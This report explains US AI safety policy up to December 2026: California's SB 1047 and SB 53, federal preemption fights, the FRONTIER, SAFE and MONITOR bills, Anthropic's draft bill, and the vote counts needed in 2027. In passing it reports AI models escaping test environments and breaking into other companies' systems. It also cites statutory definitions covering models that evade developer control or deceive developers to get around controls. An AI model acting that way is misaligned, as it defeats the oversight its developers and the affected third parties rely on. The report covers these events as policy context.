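# Making AI safety policy in the United States without federal backing

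## Who makes AI policy in the United States, and what lacking federal backing means

As of December 2026, the United States has no federal law on the dangers of the most capable AI systems. The binding rules come from states, led by California, and President Donald Trump has tried since late 2025 to stop states from making more. Politicians who want such rules therefore have to work without the federal government, and often against it.

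As a state senator, Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of advanced AI to plan against catastrophes and be able to shut down their models. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The next year Wiener introduced SB 53, a narrower bill on publishing safety plans and reporting incidents, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the governor's office justified state action by citing "the failure of the federal government to enact comprehensive, sensible AI policy".

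Within a month Wiener was running for Congress. The campaign claims on its issues page, *AI That Benefits Everyone*, that Congress "has done absolutely nothing" to govern AI, but acknowledges further down that Congress passed one narrow law on deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings). The complaint is accurate for catastrophic dangers. Wiener's opponent, Connie Chan, conceded on November 4, 2026 (Lopez, 2026, *Connie Chan concedes in congressional race to replace Pelosi*). A month later, before taking office, Wiener called for "very strong action" on AI in the new Congress's first 100 days (Lotz, 2026, *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*).

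### The harms in view

Much of AI policy has little to do with catastrophe, such as rules for chatbots that talk to children or software that screens job applicants. The politicians discussed here often care about those issues too, but they stand out for their concern about a few much larger harms. One is misuse, where somebody uses an AI model to build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Another is loss of control, where a model acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot stop it.

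California's SB 53 defines both frontier models and frontier developers. Staff of the California State Assembly described frontier models as the largest and most powerful AI systems. The statute, which AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), more exactly defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or begun to. Most of the statute's duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

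A catastrophic risk, in the same statute, is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
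- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

This narrow definition excludes job losses, a fall in share prices, and harms that build up across thousands of separate cases. It also exempts lawful activity of the federal government.

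The newest worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps develop more capable AI, speeding up further progress. Hours after winning the election, Wiener called a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, "very concerning." Many readers took the report as evidence that the AI company Anthropic had reached this stage, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Newly Elected California Congressman Scott Wiener Vows Push* (2026). By December Wiener was calling self-improving AI "the definition of loss of control" and wanted Congress to block it until strong safeguards existed, Lotz reported. SB 53 does not list self-improvement separately, so it would count as a catastrophic risk only if it threatened to cause one of the incidents above.

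### Who can do what

Congress has the widest powers. It can set rules for AI companies in every state, fund an agency to enforce them, and override conflicting state laws. It has done none of this for frontier models.

The president can sign or veto bills passed by Congress, and can use executive orders to tell federal agencies how to use the powers they already have. An executive order is not a statute and cannot repeal a state law. *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017), a legal guide from Better Balance, explains that an order must rest on a statute or on the president's own constitutional powers, and that an agency's rules can displace state law only where Congress gave the agency authority to make them. The Supreme Court has said that without such authority, a federal agency "literally has no power to act".

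These limits matter for the order that Trump signed on December 11, 2025 (The Markup, *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order*, 2025). Trump told the administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold federal money from them. Sanders and Schneier (2026) wrote in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that the order "neutered" the states' ability to regulate. That looks too strong, because the order penalizes state regulation but doesn't forbid it. A lawsuit has to succeed before it removes a law, and Levy (2026) found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order.

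States don't need federal permission to legislate. They have a general power to protect their residents' health and safety, and they can use it on any subject that the Constitution or Congress has not closed to them. McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash* counts more than 1,200 AI-related bills introduced by state lawmakers in 2025. These ranged from simple disclosure rules to bans on new data centers, and introduction is only an early step toward becoming law. Governors can also block bills by vetoing them, as California's governor did with SB 1047.

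A state attorney general is the state's chief lawyer, and in most states voters elect one directly. A state law's practical effect depends largely on whether the attorney general enforces it. Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue a developer for penalties of up to $1 million per violation; residents and competitors cannot. Attorneys general also bring cases of their own choosing. Florida's, James Uthmeier, sued the AI company OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, according to the Latin Times' *Trump's Pick for Florida Governor Byron Donalds Breaks With Him on AI* (2026).

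Cities and counties influence AI mainly by deciding whether and where companies may build, including the data centers that AI runs on. Sanders and Schneier described residents in Maryland, Arizona, North Carolina and Michigan pressing local officials to resist data centers over electricity costs and the environment. Cities have little room to regulate catastrophic risk itself, at least in California, because SB 53 cancels any local rule from 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage that risk.

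### How a bill becomes federal law

A member of the House or the Senate introduces a bill, and it goes to a committee. Most bills get no further. If the committee approves the bill and the majority party's leaders schedule a vote, the House can pass it by a simple majority, or 218 votes if all 435 members vote.

Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where 60 of the 100 senators must usually agree to end debate before a bill can go to a majority vote. This means 41 senators can block most legislation by refusing to end debate, a practice called the filibuster. Certain budget bills are exempt and need only a majority. In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws in one of these bills, but the Senate removed it.

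Both houses must pass the same text, which the president can then sign into law or veto. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators at full attendance. Unfinished bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so any AI bill still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced and start over.

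Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, when they will begin choosing which bills reach a vote. But Trump keeps the veto until January 2029, and overriding it would take Republican votes. A Democratic AI bill that Trump dislikes is therefore still unlikely to become law, though it would fail at the veto instead of before a vote.

### Preemption, floors and ceilings

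The Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Lawyers call this preemption, and nearly every argument about state AI law eventually involves it.

A federal law's effect on state rules depends on how much state law Congress chooses to displace. Suppose a state gives AI companies five days to report a dangerous malfunction, and Congress then passes a law giving them thirty. If the federal law is a *floor*, states may be stricter but not more lenient. Companies in that state must still report within five days, while a neighboring state with a sixty-day deadline would have to shorten it to thirty days or less. If the federal law is a *ceiling*, no state may be stricter, so the five-day deadline disappears and companies in every state have thirty days.

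The Clean Water Act sets a floor, so states may adopt stricter water standards than the federal ones, and have done so, according to ChangeLab Solutions' guide to preemption. Congress does not always say plainly whether it is setting a floor or a ceiling that states may not exceed. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, explains that the Supreme Court has struck down state laws for frustrating a uniform federal system or for conflicting with Congress's goal of setting a ceiling. A vaguely worded federal AI law could therefore displace more state law than some of the legislators who voted for it expected.

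A federal moratorium on state AI laws goes further than an ordinary ceiling. It bars states from making or enforcing such laws for a set number of years, and it need not put any federal rule in their place. In the example, the five-day deadline would no longer apply and nobody would have to report anything.

The case for a ceiling is that companies would face one set of rules instead of fifty. After SB 53 passed, the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, said Congress should now "advance a unified, national framework", Transformer reported in *The AI midterms have already begun* (2025). Wiener opposes broad preemption because he says states serve as laboratories, according to Newsroom America. The two positions are very far apart if the federal rules are weak or missing, and as of December 2026 they are missing. Strict federal rules would bring the positions closer,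 since a strong ceiling may protect people better than a patchwork of weak state laws.

### Three ways of lacking federal backing

Politicians can lack federal backing in quite different senses, and what they can get done depends heavily on which one applies.

In 2025, Wiener was a state official acting where Congress had passed nothing, which is the strongest of the positions. Once he had won a majority of California's legislature and the governor's signature, he could impose duties on some of the richest companies in the world. But Congress can override those duties, and SB 53 includes a clause that makes it inapplicable where federal law preempts it.

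Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, publicly attacked a White House of his own party over the possibility that it would block state AI laws, the Washington Examiner reported in *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws*. Byron Donalds, the candidate Trump backed to succeed DeSantis, also broke with the president over who should regulate AI, the Latin Times reported. State officials who act against the White House have the same legal powers as Wiener had in 2025, but they also risk federal lawsuits, lost federal money and the anger of a president whom their own voters may like.

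Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has proposed a federal AI regulator, but his party is in the minority until January 2027 and cannot pass a bill by itself. Minority members can draft legislation, question witnesses and look for allies in the majority. A candidate can do none of this and has only a platform and whatever attention the campaign attracts. Some of that attention comes from super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on an election but may not give money to a candidate or coordinate with one. In October 2025 Transformer expected the AI industry's super PACs to target both Wiener and Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote that state's AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, and was also running for Congress.

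People move between these positions. Wiener was already a candidate when Trump's December 2025 order set the White House against laws like Wiener's. In January 2027 Wiener joins a House majority, but the president can veto what it passes. The House also rewards seniority, and Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick*, thought it unclear how much influence over AI a freshman would have.

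### Timeline

- **September 29, 2024:** Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- **May 22, 2025:** The House passes a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
- **July 1, 2025:** The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.
- **September 29, 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **October 2025:** Wiener and Bores announce that they are running for Congress.
- **December 11, 2025:** Trump signs the executive order against state AI laws.
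- **December 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act.
- **January 1, 2026:** SB 53 takes effect.
- **March 2026:** The White House releases a national AI policy framework.
- **November 3, 2026:** Democrats win both houses of Congress, and Wiener wins a House seat.
- **December 3, 2026:** Wiener calls for action on AI within the new Congress's first 100 days.

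## Why Congress has not passed a law on advanced AI

Since 2025, members of Congress have tried to stop the states from regulating AI, to set federal rules for frontier developers, and to do both in one bill. None of these attempts had become law by December 4, 2026. The moratorium on state laws passed the House but failed in the Senate. The main bills on catastrophic risk were introduced in 2026, and none had reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

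### The moratorium of 2025

The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws failed even though Republicans controlled both houses and Democrats could not filibuster the budget bill that contained it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank on technology policy.

The count probably overstates the opposition. Once a provision is sure to lose, its supporters have little reason to go on record for it. Within a year, members of both parties were again proposing to limit state AI laws, this time in exchange for federal rules.

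### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Members publish discussion drafts for comment before they introduce a bill. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined the release, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

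The draft ran to 269 pages, and only part of it concerned catastrophic risk. LawAI, a research institute on AI and law, picked out three provisions. The first would have given $100 million a year to CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. The second would have required frontier developers to publish safety information and report incidents, much as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do. Under the third, private auditors licensed by CAISI, called independent verification organizations, would have checked the developers' work. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) defended using private bodies as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Developers who broke the safety rules would have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day.

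In return, states would have lost for three years the power to make or enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. State laws on activities at or after a model's release would have survived.

Accounts of how the draft would affect state frontier safety laws conflicted. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* lists state measures that the draft would not override, including SB 315, a frontier safety bill that Illinois lawmakers passed in May 2026. Trahan's office, however, wrote that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general would then enforce the federal standards. Roll Call pointed out that the draft does not distinguish between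 federalizing a law and preempting it. Trahan's office is the better authority because Trahan co-wrote the draft.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, called preemption a "generational mistake". He objected that the draft would replace the minimum standards set by existing state laws with a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, welcomed the draft's attention to loss of control but thought its federal protections were too weak to justify displacing state ones. The Washington Examiner reported that industry and labor groups also opposed the draft.

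The states might have lost little at first, because the federal duties resembled those in SB 53. The loss would have grown over the following three years, when no state could have passed its own law to address a new danger in AI development.

### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, on July 23, the same six members introduced the part on frontier developers as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this pace fast for Congress on any subject.

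The bill defines a frontier model as SB 53 does, and its definition of catastrophic risk uses the same thresholds. The duties rise with the size of the developer, as set out in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on the capabilities and risks of each new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents. These include theft of a model, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.
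- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must also retain a licensed verification organization, which continuously assesses whether the company's precautions are adequate.

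In the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), "adequate" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. The bill sets no fixed limit on the danger, so a model expected to produce cures for several diseases could pass with a higher chance of catastrophe than a model that only wrote advertisements.

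Much therefore depends on the verification organizations. The companies they judge would hire them, so they would have a motive to be lenient in order to keep their clients. The bill tries to counter this by requiring each organization to prove its independence from the AI industry to get a license. An organization would also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

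If a verification organization finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only by making a new finding of danger. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. The penalty for violating an order is up to $10 million per violation per day.

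The official in charge could raise the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations by regulation but could not lower it. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, the bill would not cover those models until Congress amended it.

FRONTIER also narrowed the preemption. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning transparency, auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risk, but they would keep their general laws, their rules on how people use AI, and their laws protecting minors. The sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. It gives no expiry date for the preemption, whereas the June draft set a three-year limit. Scott Peters, a California Democrat and cosponsor, preferred uniform standards to fifty different sets of state rules, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. ARI considered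 the bill an improvement on the earlier proposal but said it needed critical changes (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026).

### Eleven bills and no vote

The House sent FRONTIER to the Committee on Energy and Commerce the day it was introduced, and the bill was still pending there in September, according to LegiScan's page on the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In discussing the June draft, IAPP's *A view from DC* noted that only two of the four members who joined Obernolte and Trahan sat on that committee: Peters and Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican.

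Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, pushed for a markup in September. A markup is the session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. He also wanted to add rules on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Other bills moved further. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June the House Science Committee approved an Obernolte bill that would establish CAISI in law, so the administration could no longer abolish it on its own. On July 23 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow,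 suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The House did pass a related bill on September 16, about who pays for the electricity that data centers use, the Associated Press reported. The same day, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led members of both parties in asking House leaders to act on AI immediately, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

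The Senate was further behind. Gold (2026) reported on September 10 in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill within a week. Three days later, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that it was fair to ask whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel". He called for independent monitors inside AI companies.

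### What the safety groups asked for

On September 16, twenty organizations and five individuals sent the Senate's leaders a letter, which ARI (2026) published. The signatories ranged from specialist groups such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund to Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, signed as an individual. They wrote that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", and they set three minimum conditions for any federal law:

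- The government, and not the companies, sets safety standards, and the standards are binding.
- Independent evaluations are mandatory, and they take place before a company uses a model internally as well as before it releases one.
- Federal law is a floor, so states can go further.

The July version of FRONTIER partly meets the second condition, fails the third, and comes close to failing the first. A government official would decide which subjects a safety framework must cover, but each developer would choose the level of danger at which it stops.

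### Anthropic's draft

Companies were writing bills too. On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill contained proposals the company had advocated since June and called them "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

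Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Those thresholds are no laxer than those in SB 53 or FRONTIER, but the draft covers fewer dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. FRONTIER also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

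The larger difference is that FRONTIER would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model and defend the order afterwards, while Anthropic's draft would require Commerce to petition a federal court first. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the evaluators, as Hashim (2026) explained in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. A model that posed an imminent danger could therefore stay in use during the court case.

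Hashim, who edits the newsletter Transformer, collected several other objections. Evaluators could certify themselves, without a license or any standards to meet. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the court would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but not how leaving the model available might harm anyone. That omission may matter less than it seems, since Commerce's whole case would be about such harm. Calvin's stronger objection is that the draft might leave fewer ways to stop a dangerous model than exist today, because it would preempt the state frontier laws and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

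Hashim acknowledged that the draft improves on FRONTIER in places, with better provisions on company security and coverage of containment failures and automated AI research. FRONTIER also shares the draft's main fault, because it makes the Secretary's emergency order the only way for any federal official to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk.

After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Cimino also suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

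### Three bills in December

By early December 2026 the proposals had become much stricter, and Trahan had revised FRONTIER. On December 2, Sara Jacobs (a California Democrat), Celeste Maloy (a Utah Republican) and Beyer published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act (Targeted News Service). Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026).

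| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status on December 4, 2026 | Revised version of the July bill | Senate bill | House discussion draft |
| Sponsors | Trahan (D) | Schiff (D) | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) |
| Regulator | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
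| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Binding safety rules | No federal safety standards | Approval before release | Standards set by the government |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The last row shows the biggest change since the summer. In July, Trahan's own bill would have displaced California's law, but by December none of the three proposals would. Jacobs described SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wanted room for Utah to set its own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

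SAFE comes closest to what the safety groups had asked for in September. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If a model broke into another company's network during a test, the developer could have to pay for the damage even though nobody had told the model to do so. The July version of FRONTIER relied on civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, which go to the government, not the victim.

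Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement. The bill would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, limit the resources used to develop them, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

SAFE's rules might take effect too late. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other measures would begin 18 months later. If SAFE became law in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. Hashim reported in October that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks full recursive self-improvement might come in 2027. The July version of FRONTIER was somewhat quicker, giving large developers a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits.

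### What the White House did without a law

Meanwhile, the executive branch began supervising frontier models without a statute. Roll Call reported that Trump signed an order in early June 2026 setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. According to The Daily Signal, the order asks some companies to give the government 30 days to examine a model before its release.

The reviews soon had practical effects. That summer, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a preview for a small group of partners, and said it did so at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" to launch the model broadly. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concludes from the episode that government approval had become established practice. OpenAI may have been free to refuse, but it's hard to say how voluntary a request is when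 the government making it is also a customer and a potential opponent in court. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would turn this practice into law.

On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hashim and colleagues reported that the task force later gave frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. External audits were among the main requirements in FRONTIER, so the White House was asking for something Congress had debated since June but not enacted.

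Members of Congress now lobby the task force. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote to Clayton asking for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber defense, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

Executive action of this kind is quick, but the president can withdraw it just as quickly, and no federal statute sets out what a company must do to pass or how it can appeal. A law would also constrain the president. Under the July version of FRONTIER, an order to stop a model would need written findings, expire within weeks, and have to survive court review. The White House can already delay a launch by asking, so it may see little benefit in such a law.

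### Why the bills stalled

Preemption has been the most visible obstacle to a federal law. The 2025 moratorium failed because it would have preempted state laws, and safety groups opposed the June draft for the same reason, though they might otherwise have supported it. Before the draft was released, ARI was already running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

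Removing preemption may also lose Republican support. Obernolte co-led FRONTIER when it displaced state laws and had not formally joined the version that leaves them in place, although Trahan said in December that the two were still talking. This is what one would expect if Republican support depended on preemption, but the revised bill may also differ in other ways that Obernolte dislikes. Maloy's support for SAFE shows that at least one Republican does not require preemption.

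Preemption cannot fully explain why Congress has not passed a law. Obernolte's CAISI bill was meant to give a testing center a legal basis, which would take no power from the states. It cleared its committee in June but, according to Saxena, had still not reached the floor in mid-September. The most direct cause was that the Republican House leadership chose not to schedule votes. Its reasons are less clear, but leaders often avoid votes that split their own party, and Republicans were split on state AI laws.

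The filibuster gets more blame than the record supports. The moratorium was in a budget bill that could not be filibustered, and the 2026 bills never got far enough to face a filibuster. At most, the filibuster affected bills in advance, because a sponsor who knows that a bill will need 60 votes in the Senate looks for a partner in the other party from the start and makes concessions to get one.

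Lobbying is the hardest cause to weigh because it came from several sides. Industry, labor and civil society groups all objected to the June draft. By September, Schiff wrote that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation", and in October Anthropic was circulating its own bill. The companies may have influenced what a law would contain more than whether one would pass, but each new draft gave members another version to argue about.

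None of these bills reached the White House, but Trump's hostility to state AI laws affected which bills Republicans were comfortable sponsoring. The voluntary reviews also allowed the administration to say that someone was already monitoring frontier AI.

The drafting also fell behind events. In the summer, after the sponsors had written the June text, AI models escaped their test environments and broke into other companies' systems. By autumn, the people most concerned about safety saw the bill as weak, though it had seemed ambitious in June. The sponsors were still revising it in December, a month before all unfinished bills expired.

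### The votes needed in 2027

The new Congress removes one obstacle, because Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach the floor. The morning after the election, before the counts were final, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats looked likely to hold as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats.

With 261 seats, House Democrats could lose 43 of their own votes and still have the 218 they need. In the Senate, 56 Democrats would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes and end a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Each Democrat who votes no, and each seat fewer that Democrats hold, raises the number of Republicans needed in that chamber by one.

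| | Votes needed | Democrats, on the early count | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 261 | 0 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 261 | 29 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Hashim expected a bill stronger than the July version of FRONTIER to pass in the first few months of 2027. It seems possible to win over four Republican senators, given the bipartisan sponsorship of 2026. Democrats could also abolish the filibuster with a simple majority if nearly all of them agreed. But the forecast depends on Trump signing the bill, which Hashim concedes is uncertain.

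Congress looks much further from overriding a veto. Five House Republicans put their names to one of the frontier AI bills or drafts in 2026: Obernolte, Houchin, Maloy, Moran and Scott Franklin of Florida. Even if all five return in January and vote to override, Democrats would still need 24 more Republicans.

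## What the California and New York AI safety laws require, and how they were narrowed

While Congress was still drafting legislation, California and New York enacted frontier AI laws. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents. Neither law forbids developers to release a dangerous model. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have done so.

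### SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied regardless of a developer's revenue. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and expensive modifications of such models.

Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol clear enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500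 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model committing crimes with little human oversight.

The bill's central rule barred developers from releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill set no numerical threshold for "unreasonable". To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider the quality of its safety protocol and compare it with those of similar developers.

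Other provisions supported the ban. Developers had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Companies that rent out large computing clusters had to find out who their biggest customers were and whether those customers meant to train a covered model. The attorney general could sue for damages and ask a court to order a developer to stop. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one.

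The legislature had already softened the bill by then. The July 2024 version (LegiScan, 2024) would have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division. It would also have required executives to certify compliance under penalty of perjury and safety protocols to give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm. The August amendments removed the agency and the perjury clause and required only "reasonable care". But they made the bill stricter in one respect, by moving the first audits from 2028 to 2026.

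Support fell as the bill advanced. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, but approved the amended version 30 to 9 in August, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). The Assembly vote was 48 to 16, six short of the 54 votes needed there to override a veto, which takes two-thirds of each house in California.

### Newsom's reasons

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also rejected the argument that states should leave such risks to the federal government, and thought a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

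Newsom objected to the bill's method. He thought that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. The bill would also have applied the same strict rules to a large model whether it was helping to run a power plant or answering simple questions. Newsom wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. He also mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

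The complaint about size is the weakest of these, because if small models may also be dangerous, that is a reason to cover more models and does little to justify leaving large ones uncovered. A year later Newsom signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

The complaint about use raises a choice between requiring developers to make the model itself safe and restricting what people do with it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that restrictions on use come too late, because nobody can enforce them on users, let alone on the AI systems. This is persuasive for catastrophic misuse, since someone building a biological weapon will ignore such restrictions. It is less persuasive for ordinary harms, such as a biased hiring tool, where the user is a company that a regulator can identify and fine.

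Wiener answered that the veto left the companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", as Legal Dive reported.

### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

After the veto, a working group advising the governor produced the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. It recommended that companies design their own precautions and disclose them, and that the government check what they disclose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, summarizes this approach in its title. Wiener built SB 53 on this approach, and the statute's findings cite the working group.

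SB 53 therefore does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It also has no shutdown requirement and does not require audits or checks on the customers of computing clusters. The attorney general can seek penalties under the act but not damages.

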